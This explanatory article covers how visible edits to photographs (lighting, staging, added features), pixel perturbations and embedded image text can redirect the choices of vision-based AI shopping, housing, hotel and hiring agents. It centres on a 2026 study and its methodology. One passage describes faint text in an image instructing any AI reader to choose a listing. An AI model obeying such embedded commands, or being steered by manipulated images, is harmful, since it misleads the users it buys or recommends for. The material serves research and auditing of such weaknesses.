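# Adversarial visual manipulation of vision-based AI agents and human observers

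## Vision-based agents and the images they choose between

Adversarial visual manipulation means altering an image so that its viewer, whether a person or a vision-based agent, makes a different decision. A vision-based agent is software that acts or chooses for a user based on what a model sees in pictures. Such an agent might compare product listings, hotel rooms, houses for sale or photographs of job candidates, then recommend one or make a purchase itself. Computer scientists have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a program mislabel it. Newer research studies changes that anyone can see, such as warmer light or a more attractive background. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current models on these four kinds of choice and measured how far such edits changed what the models chose.

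Suppose a seller lists a backpack on an online marketplace, photographed against a plain white background. A dozen rivals sell similar bags at similar prices, and a customer has asked an agent to find a good one. The agent has little besides the photographs to base its choice on, so the seller has an interest in how it interprets them.

### From pixels to a purchase

A vision-based agent processes images with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. In *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on VLMs, Vo (2026) divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two.

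A computer stores the backpack photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (for red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. The encoder cuts the grid into small squares called patches and converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. It then updates each vector using the others, so that the vector for a piece of strap also reflects the bag around it. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a typical design, in which a component called the projector translates these vectors into the form that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model receives the results, called visual tokens, together with the user's text.

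The encoder of Gemma 3, an openly available model from Google, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then averages neighbouring ones until 256 visual tokens remain, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token therefore represents an area of 56 × 56 pixels. Commercial models follow a broadly similar scheme. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6 Astra covers an image with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so a photograph of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels takes up 1,024 patches, for which the company bills 1,229 tokens. The guide also states that the system may resize an image first and that the model does not process file names or metadata, so the seller's photograph can influence such a model only through its pixels.

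Some earlier systems used encoders that picked out individual objects and passed those on, as Vo describes. A patch-based encoder passes on the whole scene, so the white backdrop enters the sequence along with the bag's zips and straps. Training may have taught the model to give the backdrop little weight when somebody asks about the bag, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. If **v** stands for the visual tokens and *t*₁, *t*₂, … for the text, the model assigns each possible next token a probability

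p(*tᵢ* | *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁, **v**)

and picks from that distribution. An answer such as "the second backpack" is the outcome of probabilities that depend on **v**. A different photograph of the same bag gives a different **v**, and possibly a different answer.

Ordinary software turns the model's answer into an action. In the simplest arrangement, the software puts the competing product photographs and an instruction into a single request. Cherep and colleagues tell the model it is a shopping agent with two products in front of it and ask, "Which one would you recommend buying?" Their test ends with the model's reply. In a deployed agent, the software then reads the chosen product's name from the reply and adds it to a shortlist, or opens the listing and pays. Some agents operate a web page from screenshots. The model then returns the coordinates of a point, and the software converts them to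 a position on the screen and clicks there. The purchase may go through before any person has looked at the photographs side by side.

### Pixels, presentation and commands

The seller, or someone acting for the seller, could exploit this process by adding a perturbation to the backpack photograph. A perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values, computed to alter a model's output. It would raise some values by one or two and lower others, in a pattern worked out with the help of a model. A shopper would probably not notice any change to the bag or the white background.

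A presentation edit is a visible, natural-looking change to an image's lighting, background, framing or staging that is meant to leave the subject (the product, place or person shown) unchanged. For example, the backpack might move from the white background to a forest trail in evening light, with a hiker's hand on the strap. Photographers have always made such changes, but they now take less work because an image-editing model can produce the forest trail from a one-sentence instruction.

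The image could also contain a command, such as a line of faint or tiny text in a corner instructing any AI system reading the page to select this listing. Unlike perturbations and presentation edits, which shift the agent's own judgement, a command tells the agent what to choose.

### The origin of adversarial examples

Perturbations have the longer scientific history. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a trained network assign it a wrong label of their choosing. They succeeded with every image they tried, and named the results adversarial examples. In one set of photographs, the altered copies were hard to tell from the originals, yet AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every copy an ostrich. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. One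 small network for reading handwritten digits made no errors under random noise of size 0.1 (with pixel values running from 0 to 1), but got every digit wrong under computed changes averaging 0.058. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how small changes could have such large effects. If a model multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and sums the results, shifting every input by a tiny amount *ε*, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the total by *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. With hundreds of thousands of inputs, a change too small to see adds up to a large one. They argued that modern networks behave linearly enough for this to happen, and in their best-known example a network labelled a panda a gibbon after an invisible alteration. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial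 Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that attacks on learning systems are older than this, citing an email spam filter. Researchers are still studying how general the weakness is, in work such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### What an attacker needs to know

Both of these early methods use the network's gradient, which gives, for each number in the image, the direction and rate at which the output would change if that number rose slightly. Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's internals. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has that access, meaning the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) and its gradients, and black-box if the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

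Whether the backpack seller can get the model's parameters depends on the model. Anyone can download Gemma 3's, but only OpenAI has GPT-6 Astra's. A seller who wants to influence an agent built on GPT-6 Astra can at most send the model photographs and read its replies. The seller may not even know which model the customer's agent uses.

Attackers can get around this through transfer, the effect on one model, or on people, of a change computed with another model. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that digits altered to defeat one network also caused errors in others, including networks trained on entirely different data. Across their pairs of digit-reading models, the error rate on these transferred examples ranged from 2% to 87%. Later attackers improved their odds by computing a change against several models at once, reasoning that an image that fools five models will probably fool a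 sixth. Because nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had to rely on transfer in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, using ten networks to build perturbations that they then showed to people.

Presentation edits do not need gradients. Cherep and colleagues used the choices and written comments of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, to guide their search, then showed the finished images to that model and eight others. Their attack is therefore black-box, and the results on the other eight models also test whether it transfers. An ordinary seller could do the same with only paid access to a commercial model.

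### A wrong label and a changed preference

When a classifier labels a cat a dog, it has made a mistake, and the literature on adversarial examples depends on that notion. Elsayed and colleagues adopt a definition on which such inputs are "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". They insist that the change need not be invisible and that the model's answer need not differ from a human one. If the definition included either condition, an adversarial example for people would be impossible by definition, and that was the very thing they hoped to find. (Wiyatno and colleagues do build a human standard into their definition: the input must still look valid to a person.)

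Even for photographs of cats and dogs, the true label needs defining once the image is perturbed, because the image no longer records a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues assume that the perturbation is too small to change the label people gave the clean image, so that label is still the right answer. This seems reasonable, since a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat, and a system that answers "dog" is wrong.

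Suppose an agent choosing between two similarly priced hotels picks the first, then switches after the second hotel's owner replaces the lobby photograph with one in amber evening light. Either choice may not be a mistake, since travellers differ, both hotels may be good, and there is no correct label to score the choice against. An accuracy test would miss the switch because the model may describe both lobbies correctly before and after the photograph changes.

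The agent can still be criticized for switching its choice when the lighting in the image changes but the lobby does not. If it had been responding only to the hotel, the new lighting should not have affected its choices. Evidence for a shift in preference therefore has to be comparative. It consists of the choice probability, which is the share of paired comparisons that an image or a version of it wins, and how that share changes when only the presentation differs. This standard is measurable, though weaker than showing that the model was wrong.

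The standard is also imprecise. A photograph of the backpack lying open shows the compartments, and a careful buyer might sensibly prefer the listing that shows more. Cherep and colleagues hold the core object or scene fixed but allow changes to attributes and minor amenities, some of which could be worth having, and they acknowledge that the boundary between presentation and substance is fuzzy in places. Part of any shift they measure may therefore be a reasonable response to what the picture shows, though they admit it is hard to say how large a part.

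The word "adversarial" suits visible edits less well than it suits perturbations, because it suggests an opponent, a mistake and, by association, a change that nobody would notice. When a seller uses a nicer photograph, all three may be absent. Cherep and colleagues state that their edits "are not adversarial perturbations" and typically involve no intent to deceive, and they distinguish their work from older research because people can see what has changed. This describes the images fairly but doesn't settle how people will use them. They also warn that their search procedure could help anyone who wants to manipulate an agent.

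### Who would make such edits, and what they would need to know

Sellers have the most obvious motive, and they don't need to understand VLMs to act on it. Once enough customers shop through agents, a seller who tests several photographs and keeps the one that sells best will end up with one that agents favour. Cherep and colleagues expect that such competition may expose weaknesses of this kind even if nobody sets out to exploit them. Attackers would search for these weaknesses deliberately, perhaps to promote inferior goods. A marketplace is in a stronger position than sellers or attackers because it controls every image on its pages. It could restyle the photographs of favoured listings, or restyle all of them alike so that none gains an advantage. Auditors could use the same edits to find and report what sways the agent before anyone else runs the search, which is the paper's stated purpose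 for its method.

Some customers stand to lose more than others. A photograph has much less influence on the agent's choice when the customer asks for a waterproof 25-litre bag with a laptop sleeve than when the customer asks for a good backpack. Cherep and colleagues raise the possibility that agents will best serve people who can state their wishes clearly enough to override the model's own biases. In hiring, the person harmed by a vague instruction is the candidate, who did not write it.

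Whether this should worry customers, marketplaces or regulators depends on three questions. The first is whether a change of presentation can redirect an agent's choice. In Cherep and colleagues' tests, a single round of editing raised an image's chance of selection by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, which is a substantial effect. The second is whether a program can find effective edits automatically, without a photographer's or marketer's skill. If it can, every seller on the site can use the technique. The third is whether the same images also sway people, as the paper's smaller experiments with human participants indicate. If they do, the agent shares a weakness with its user, and handing the decision back to the user would not remove it.

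## Setting up a fair choice test

Cherep and colleagues used a paired forced-choice test to find out whether changing how an image is presented can change an agent's choice. They showed a VLM two images and asked which it would recommend, with no option to decline. Then they swapped the images and asked again. Each image came in three versions: the original, a zero-shot edit (made in one step from a general instruction such as "make this more appealing") and an optimised edit (made by repeatedly proposing edits, comparing them and selecting among them). Counting wins over many pairs gives a choice probability for each version.

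### Four tasks and their pictures

The test covers four tasks with 100 images each. The products come from the Amazon Berkeley Objects collection, which Collins, Goel and colleagues (*ABO*, 2021) assembled from catalogue images and 3D models of household goods. Cherep and colleagues sampled 20 popular categories, or about five items per category.

The houses come from *House price estimation from visual and textual features* (2016), a dataset of 535 Californian homes priced between $22,000 and $5,858,000. A model that prefers a mansion to a shack is mostly responding to the building, so Cherep and colleagues kept only houses within half a standard deviation of the mean price and drew 100 at random. This filter is rough, because houses with the same price can look very different, but it removes the extremes.

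The job candidates are fictional, and their pictures come from *StyleGAN-Human* (2022), a system that generates photorealistic images of people. The advantage is that no real applicant's photograph is judged, but the candidates also have no qualifications, so a recruiter has no correct choice to make. The hotel pictures show rooms and lobbies and come from *The effects of the aesthetics and composition of hotels' digital photo images* (Cuesta-Valiño, Kazakov and colleagues, 2023), a study of how the look of hotel photographs affects online bookings.

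The other three tasks use instructions as short as those for the shopping task, with the model acting as a travel agent, a real estate agent or a recruiter. In the hotel task, for instance, it gets no price, location or reviews, and isn't told what the client wants. The photograph therefore probably influences its choice more than it would in a full listing.

### Why the originals went through the editor too

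The house photographs range from 250 × 187 pixels to 1484 × 1484. If the researchers had edited only some of them, the edited pictures would have come out square and sharp, while the rest would have stayed small and oblong. A model might then have preferred the edited houses for their resolution, and the researchers would have mistakenly attributed that preference to the landscaping.

They therefore passed every image through the same editing model, Google's Nano Banana, which enlarged it and made it square. The results are what the paper calls the "original" versions. This puts all the images on a comparable footing at the start, at the price of a slightly odd baseline, because the "original" is no longer the picture a seller uploaded. (Making an oblong photograph square means cropping it, stretching it or inventing something at the edges.)

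An optimised image may still have gone through the editor many more times than an original, which goes through only once. If repeated editing leaves a trace that makes models more likely to choose an image, such as smoother surfaces, the measured effect of presentation would include the effect of that trace. A better control would be to run the originals through the editor equally often with an instruction to change nothing, but the paper does not describe doing this.

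### Different items in every pair

The test never shows a model two versions of the same item. An optimised photograph of one backpack meets the original photograph of a different backpack. Products compete only within their category, and hotel images only with others of the same type, while any house can meet any other house and any candidate any other candidate. (The search for effective edits works differently, and does compare versions of one item.)

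Using two different backpacks makes the test harder to pass and more like a marketplace. If the model saw the same backpack twice, once on a white background and once on a forest trail, only the presentation would differ, and even a trivial preference could settle every comparison. With different backpacks, the test can show whether presentation outweighs real differences in pockets, colour and shape often enough to matter. The test assumes that the edits don't change the backpacks themselves, which has to be checked separately.

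### Both orders

VLMs often favour an image because of where it appears in the request. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) measured this on pairs of generated images for which people had already picked the better one. GPT-5 agreed with the human choice on 88.7% of pairs in the benchmark's original order but on 56.1% when the images were swapped, so it must have changed its verdict on at least 32.6% of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement fell from 91.7% to 61.5%. Neither model was among Cherep and colleagues' nine, but close relatives of both were.

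The size of the bias varies widely between models, at least when they judge text. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins departed from one half, and found 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the nine, appears to be strongly biased. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of its text comparisons showed an order bias. In 794 of those, it picked whichever text came second both times, and it favoured the first position in only one.

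Repeating a question with the options in the same order doesn't reveal order bias. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a model compared edited videos. Repeated runs in the same order agreed on 83% to 87% of verdicts, but swapping the videos greatly changed the win rates. High confidence doesn't rule out order bias either. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined pairs of search results on which models contradicted themselves after a swap, and in about 75% of these cases the model's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders.

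Cherep and colleagues present each pair to the model twice, once in each order. If the model's answer is the same item both times, they count the answer. Otherwise, they mark the pair as inconsistent and either discard it, as in the main comparison, or analyse it separately.

### What discarding does to the estimate

Suppose a model chooses between an edited and an unedited photograph in 100 pairs, and sees each pair in both orders. It picks the edited photograph both times in 60 pairs and the unedited one both times in 20. In the other 20, its choice changes with the order. Discarding those 20 pairs gives the edited version 60 wins out of 80, or 75%. Counting each of them as half a win for either side gives 70%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes only the pairs on which the model had a stable preference.

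Discarding pairs whose verdict reverses after a swap removes mostly near-ties, so the remaining pairs look more decisive than the full set. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini judged which of two school texts was easier to understand. It kept its verdict after a swap on 96% of the pairs that human ratings placed furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that a reversed verdict amounts to a tie, meaning the two items are too close for the model to separate.

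Random variation in the answers has a similar effect. If the edited backpack wins any single showing with probability 0.73, independently each time, it wins both showings 53% of the time, loses both 7% of the time, and splits them otherwise. Among the pairs where both showings have the same winner, it wins 88%. This is close to a worst case, because a model that varied so much would give the same answer to only 61% of repeated questions, well below the 83% to 87% in *MEDit-Bench*. Still, the error always makes the effect look larger.

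How much this matters depends on how many pairs were discarded. The paper's text doesn't give that number for the main test, but it could be large. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of written answers in both orders, and found inconsistency rates of 25%, 44% and 76%.

Another way to handle order is to place the images at random and ask once, which takes half as many queries. The benchmark GenAI-Bench does this, according to *EditReward* (2025). A preference for the first position then favors no version on average, but the answers it decided stay in the data and pull every result towards 50%, so a real effect looks smaller than it is. It is also possible to estimate the order effect and subtract it, as *BayesJudge* does with a separate position term for each model. This keeps all the answers but assumes that the bias has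 a simple form. Discarding contradictory answers is reasonable for testing whether stable preferences exist, but predicting what an agent will do when it sees each page once, in one order, requires counting them.

### Forcing a choice

The model could also have had a third option, "no preference". One reason to leave it out is that models declare ties too readily. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that when a model scored written responses one at a time, 67% of pairs received identical scores. Comparing the responses directly nearly always produced a winner and recovered real differences that the scores had hidden. A slight preference for evening light might never show up if the model could call the two hotels equal.

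The objection to forcing a choice is that the answer can look like a preference when there is none. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes verdicts that appear decisive even though the same model's separate scores for the two responses barely differ. This is a serious problem for a single purchase, but it matters less for an average over thousands of comparisons, because random answers come out near 50% and a consistent lean of a few points can still be seen.

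A tie option would also introduce a new variable, since models may differ in how readily they use it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses the labels A, B and Tie for written answers, and includes pairs with real but moderate differences in quality to test whether the judge can still tell them apart. Cherep and colleagues get something like a tie label indirectly, since contradictory choices across the two orders are evidence of no clear preference.

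Whether a forced choice is realistic depends on the agent. An agent told to buy a backpack has to pick one, but an agent that reports back to its user could say that two bags look equally good and ask about the budget. A forced choice overstates how often presentation would decide the outcome for the second kind of agent.

### From wins to utilities

Cherep and colleagues interpret the choices with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each image *a* a number U(*a*), its utility, which stands for how attractive the image is to the model that is choosing. The probability that *a* beats *b* is

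P(*a* beats *b*) = σ(U(*a*) − U(*b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any gap in utility into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. Only differences between utilities matter, so adding 5 to every utility would leave the probabilities unchanged. A utility is a summary of choices and isn't observed directly, and the formula doesn't imply that anything inside the VLM corresponds to it.

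In an idealised case, all the backpacks are equally good and only the version of the photograph affects the choice. If the original has utility 0, the zero-shot edit 1.0 and the optimised edit 1.6, then the zero-shot edit beats the original 73% of the time (a gap of 1.0). The optimised edit beats the original 83% of the time (a gap of 1.6) and the zero-shot edit 65% of the time (a gap of 0.6).

| Version | Wins against original | Wins against zero-shot | Wins against optimised | Average choice probability |
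|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (U = 0) | – | 27% | 17% | 0.22 |
| Zero-shot (U = 1.0) | 73% | – | 35% | 0.54 |
| Optimised (U = 1.6) | 83% | 65% | – | 0.74 |

The last column corresponds to the kind of number the paper reports, and it is easy to mistake for the win rate against the original. The optimised version averages 0.74 but beats the original in 83% of comparisons. Its average is lower because half of its comparisons are against zero-shot edits, which are harder to beat. The zero-shot version beats the original 73% of the time. Its average is only 0.54, barely better than chance, because it loses most of its comparisons with the optimised version.

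The three averages sum to 1.5. Each comparison has one winner, so the win rates across the three pairings total 3. Each version's average is taken over two pairings, which halves that total. One version's average therefore can't rise unless another's falls. If optimisation added nothing and both edits had utility 1.0, each would still average 0.62 and the original 0.27.

Cherep and colleagues give the sum as about 1.5, but their published averages for individual models add up to between 1.51 and 1.58. One possible reason is that pairs were discarded unevenly. If the answers in the example varied independently between the two orders, 72% of the pairs of original and optimised images would be kept, but only 54% of the pairs of zero-shot and optimised images. The averages would then include too many of the optimised version's easier comparisons, and the sum would be 1.53.

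Differences in quality between real backpacks also change the win rate. Suppose a zero-shot edit is still worth 1.0, but the bag in the edited picture is 2.0 more attractive than its rival in half of the pairs and 2.0 less attractive in the other half. It wins 95% of the first group and 27% of the second, an average of 61%, compared with 73% when the bags were equally attractive. The same edit therefore shifts choices more when the items are closely matched, which makes comparisons between tasks risky. If edits move choices more for job candidates than for products, the candidates may have been more alike before the edit.

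### The regression behind the published figures

The paper uses Bradley–Terry to explain the idea of a utility, but calculates its results with a linear probability model, which is an ordinary regression on an outcome coded as 1 or 0. Each comparison becomes two rows of data, one per image, with a 1 for the chosen image and a 0 for the other. The coefficients can be read as percentage points. In the example above, going from the original to the zero-shot version adds 32 points, from 0.22 to 0.54.

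A straight line can predict a probability below 0 or above 1, so statisticians often prefer a curve like σ for yes-or-no outcomes. The choice makes little difference here because the main regressions include every combination of version, search method, VLM and either task or item category, so their predictions are the averages within each combination. The published figures average over opponents because the regressions don't include the opponent's version.

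An estimated marginal mean then averages those predictions with equal weight for each combination. Say an edited image wins 80% of 900 comparisons with one VLM and 60% of 300 with another. The marginal mean is 70%, while pooling the comparisons gives 75% because the first VLM supplied more of them. Equal weighting is useful when the researchers have discarded more answers from some models than from others.

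The last step is to estimate how precise the results are. The two rows from one comparison carry the same information, since one image's win is the other's loss. Answers about the same two backpacks are also likely to be similar, even when they come from different VLMs. Treating every row as independent would therefore make the results look far more certain than they are. Clustering the standard errors by pair corrects for this by allowing rows from the same pair to be correlated. It doesn't account for the same photograph appearing in many pairs. An attractive backpack will win against several rivals, and those wins are not independent either, so the paper's confidence intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

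### Two options and a full page

A shopper's agent usually sees more than two backpacks. A rule associated with the psychologist R. Duncan Luce covers larger sets and reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two options. Under this rule, an option's share of choices is e^U divided by the sum of e^U over everything on the page. With a dozen equally good rivals, all with original photographs, the seller's bag starts at 1 in 13, or 7.7%. An optimised photograph with utility 1.6 raises that to 29%. The same edit takes the bag from 50% to 83% in a paired test, but 83% is not a forecast of market share. If all twelve rivals optimise their photographs equally well, each bag's share returns to 7.7%.

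Luce's rule assumes that adding a thirteenth listing leaves the relative odds of the other twelve unchanged, which may not hold for a VLM reading a crowded page. Order is also harder to control in a longer list. A test can show two images in both orders, but thirteen listings have more than six billion possible orders. Brocai and Becker note that judging a whole list adds position effects that their analysis of pairs doesn't cover. Cherep and colleagues tested only pairs, which cleanly measures whether presentation changes a choice, but not how large the change would be on a real results page.

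## Checking that the subject has not changed

The paired test measures the effect of presentation only if the edited photograph still shows the seller's backpack. An editing model asked to make the backpack more appealing could draw a better one, with leather trim and an extra pocket, and a VLM that chose it would be responding to the backpack itself rather than how it was presented. Cherep and colleagues try to rule this out with an identity constraint, a yes-or-no test of whether two images show the same thing.

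### The constraint and three ways to enforce it

Call the original photograph *x*₀ and an edited one *x*. The test is a function I(*x*, *x*₀) that equals 1 if both images show the same object, person or place, and 0 otherwise. The search for effective edits then has the form

maximise U(*x*) subject to I(*x*, *x*₀) = 1

where U is the utility from the Bradley–Terry model. Each new image has to match the original, and matching the previous round's image isn't enough. This matters because edits accumulate. If the straps grew slightly wider in each of ten rounds, every version would resemble the one before it and the last bag would still be a different product. In later rounds the researchers give the editor the original photograph again, along with an edited version, which should limit such drift.

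The formula doesn't specify how to compute I. The simplest method is to instruct the editor not to change the subject, and Cherep and colleagues rely on this. Their product prompt ends, "Keep the product itself exactly unchanged", and they report that Nano Banana generally follows this instruction, but their search doesn't verify that it has. Some of their prompts also work against the instruction. In the search method whose images they later checked, they prompt for "substantive changes" in new proposals and discourage small ones. For hotels, they list amenities among the things that may change.

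A similarity threshold is stricter. Software scores how alike the two images are and rejects any edit that scores below a cut-off. Alternatively, a VLM or a person can compare each edit with a list of features that must stay the same, such as the number of pockets. This could catch an added pocket that a general score would miss, but VLMs make mistakes and people are slow. The project generated more than 125,000 images, so having people check every one was hardly practical.

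### What similarity scores miss

Three common scores measure how similar two images are. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern at matching positions in the two images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images through a trained network and adds up the weighted differences between the network's internal activations, as *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes. CLIP similarity compares two vectors, one per image, from a model trained to match pictures with captions.

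SSIM falls when the backpack moves to a forest trail, even if the bag is identical. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, calls SSIM a shallow function that overlooks much of human perception, and found that network activations match people's similarity judgements far better. But LPIPS also compares images position by position and averages the differences, so zooming in on the bag may change the score more than adding a pocket would. CLIP tolerates movement better, but it can give two similar backpacks nearly the same vector. Backgrounds and secondary objects can also dominate a vector that represents a whole image. *MMShopBench* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, addresses this by letting the agent crop the picture first.

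A threshold on any of these scores could therefore reject an unchanged backpack in a new setting and accept a house with new siding, because the rest of the street looks the same. Cutting the subject out of both pictures before comparing them would help with backpacks, but less with houses, since someone has to decide whether the patio belongs to the subject. Cherep and colleagues calculate all three scores, and two of them also with the backgrounds removed, but they use them to study what a defence does to the images, not to reject edits.

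### The matching experiment

The researchers afterwards had people check whether the subject of each image had stayed the same. They used all 400 original images and the optimised versions from one of their three search methods. For each task, participants recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, had to match ten originals with their optimised versions. Each pair was to receive two matchings, or 800 in total, which implies about 20 participants.

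Both raters mismatched 11 of the 400 pairs (2.75%). Ten of these pairs showed people and the eleventh showed a frying pan. The researchers attribute two of the failures to the source images, which include two very similar steel pans and what appears to be the same person twice. In their own review, they flagged 13 images as possibly showing a changed subject, close to the raters' total.

Average accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 10% for random matching. One participant got only 17.5% right, and without that person the average rises to 89.1%. Each extra minute on the task was associated with an 11.2% increase in the odds of a correct match, and predicted accuracy ranged from 77.8% for the fastest participant to 93.1% for the slowest. Haste probably explains many of the errors, though careful people may just work more slowly.

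The 2.75% figure is lenient because it counts a pair only if both raters mismatched it. An accuracy of 85.5% means about 116 wrong matches out of 800. The 11 pairs that both raters got wrong account for 22 of those, so one of the two raters must have mismatched each of roughly 94 other pairs. In total, about a quarter of the pairs were mismatched by at least one rater, though this overstates the number of altered subjects because a rater who swaps two candidates makes two errors at once.

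Failure rates also differed widely between tasks, with both raters failing on 10% of the people, 1% of the products and none of the houses or hotels. Carelessness alone would have spread the failures more evenly. The search often replaced a full-length picture in casual clothes with a head-and-shoulders portrait in a suit, which left raters little besides the face to compare. Some of these faces may have changed, or they may have been too small in the originals to compare.

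Products were easier to match, partly because of the test's design. With about five products in each of 20 categories, an item in a random set of ten would be the only one of its kind about two thirds of the time. A participant who sees one backpack among lamps and pans can match it correctly even if the editor has added a pocket. A harder test would show the optimised backpack beside the original and several near-copies with different pockets or trim.

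### Recognisable but more valuable

The matching experiment can show that these are recognisably the same houses, hotels and people, but not that a buyer, guest or recruiter should value them as before. A house with a new swimming pool would pass the test easily, because the roof, windows and street still identify it, but it would be worth more if the pool existed. Cherep and colleagues' summaries of what changed include pools, patios and new siding on houses, marble tables and wood panelling in hotels, and suits on job candidates.

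Sorting the edits by what they alter makes the problem clearer.

| Task | Light and framing | Staging | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | Dusk sky, warmer colours | Garden furniture, no parked cars | Pool, patio, new siding |
| Hotels | Amber light | Flowers, guests in formal dress | Marble tables, wood panelling |
| Job candidates | Head-and-shoulders crop | Suit, office background | None, as no qualifications are visible |
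| Products | Sunset tones, directional shadows | Plants, a kitchen, a hand | A different material |

A rational chooser should give almost no weight to light, because a house photographed at dusk is still the same house. Framing deserves some attention if a crop hides a motorway. Substance should count if it is real. Staging is harder to judge because its relevance depends on the task. The seller of a house will probably take a new sofa with them, whereas a hotel guest can use the one in the room. Removing a parked car from a picture is harmless, but removing a power line misleads the buyer because the line will still be there. A recruiter might reasonably infer that a candidate wearing a suit takes the application seriously, but not if an editing model added the suit.

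California makes a similar distinction for property advertising. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 723* (2025), requires estate agents to disclose altered photographs and provide the originals. It covers adding, removing or changing elements such as furniture, paving, planting, façades and utility poles. It exempts changes to lighting, colour, angle, cropping and exposure that don't alter how the picture represents the property. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to The Real Deal (2026), a property news outlet.

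By that standard, most of the house edits would need a disclosure. The paper groups the edits from the search method it checked into five themes, four of which involve changes to paving, planting, structures or utilities. The fifth is twilight lighting, and the editor often switched on the lamps too. The change in lighting seems exempt by itself, but Inman (2026), another trade publication, lists turning on lights among the edits that now require disclosure, along with greening the grass. The law doesn't settle what a rational buyer may take into account, since it treats a virtual sofa and a virtual façade alike. It does show that a workable line can be drawn between adjusting a photograph and altering what it depicts.

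An editor can also cross that boundary without being asked. *AB 2025* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill to extend the rule to rentals, quotes an artist who compared a Detroit rental listing with a street-level photograph of the same property. She complained that landlords use AI to furnish their pictures and that it also cleans up the walls, paint and windows. An instruction to keep the structure unchanged might not prevent this, because repainting a wall does not change the structure.

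### The researchers' reply

Cherep and colleagues accept that it may be rational to consider some of the added features, but reply that these are features of presentation that sellers could change. Image editing on online platforms may well change them.

This is a good answer for anyone who wants to know how an agent will behave on a real marketplace. The committee's analysis lists several services that advertise photorealistic staging within minutes, so agents will see such pictures whether or not the edits are fair. It is a weaker defence of the paper's conclusion that models show strong visual preferences "even when primary semantic content is held constant", because a pool is by any ordinary reading part of the content of a picture of a house.

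The distinction also affects the remedy. Suppose an agent recommends the house with the pool because buyers like pools. Its reasoning is sound but the photograph is false, so the remedy is to check the photograph against the original. If the agent instead prefers the house because of a purple sky, the choice is poor even if the photograph is genuine. Restyling the competing images might correct that preference, but it would not fix a false pool unless it also removed the pool. The choice probabilities in the paper combine both kinds of error.

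### A stricter test

A stricter test would allow changes only to lighting, cropping and background. Ordinary photo software can brighten or crop a picture by a fixed rule without adding objects such as a patio, so those changes wouldn't need a generative editor. For the background, a researcher could cut the original backpack out of its photograph and paste it onto the forest trail, leaving the bag's pixels unchanged. The result might look less natural, but any shift in choice would come from the setting.

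A researcher who has to use a generative editor can check whether it changed anything it was told to preserve. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) tells its editor to preserve the facial expression in portraits and separately checks whether the expression has changed. The same approach would work for windows and siding.

Several studies come close to this standard. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) altered only the styling code of one item on copies of pages from five websites, including Amazon and Booking, so the item's content stayed identical. They ran four agents 50 times on each version. Coloured backgrounds behind the item raised its share of clicks by 11.7 percentage points on average, and enlarging its panel also raised it. This is good evidence that presentation alone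 can redirect an agent. But these backgrounds were panels on the web page, and the photograph inside the panel kept its own light and setting. Blurring only the photograph rarely reduced clicks, which suggests that these agents relied mostly on the text beside it.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, asked eight VLMs to score how well 500 generated images matched their descriptions, then repeated the test after simple changes to the images, such as raising the brightness or adding a black border. Neither change affects what a picture shows, so any change in score is an error. Brightening raised GPT-4.1's average score by 6.4% for animals and 3.1% for indoor scenes, and left it almost unchanged for outdoor scenes. With GPT-4o, the effect ranged from a 2.2% fall for people to a 13.7% rise for indoor scenes. Brightness alone can therefore influence a VLM's judgement,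 though the effects are mostly small and the models weren't choosing anything to buy.

*Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) tested VLMs on rendered shelves of twelve products, varying the camera angle while keeping the products the same. The preferences of three commercial models barely changed. But the new angle applied to the whole shelf, so unlike a seller's edit, it did not favor any one product.

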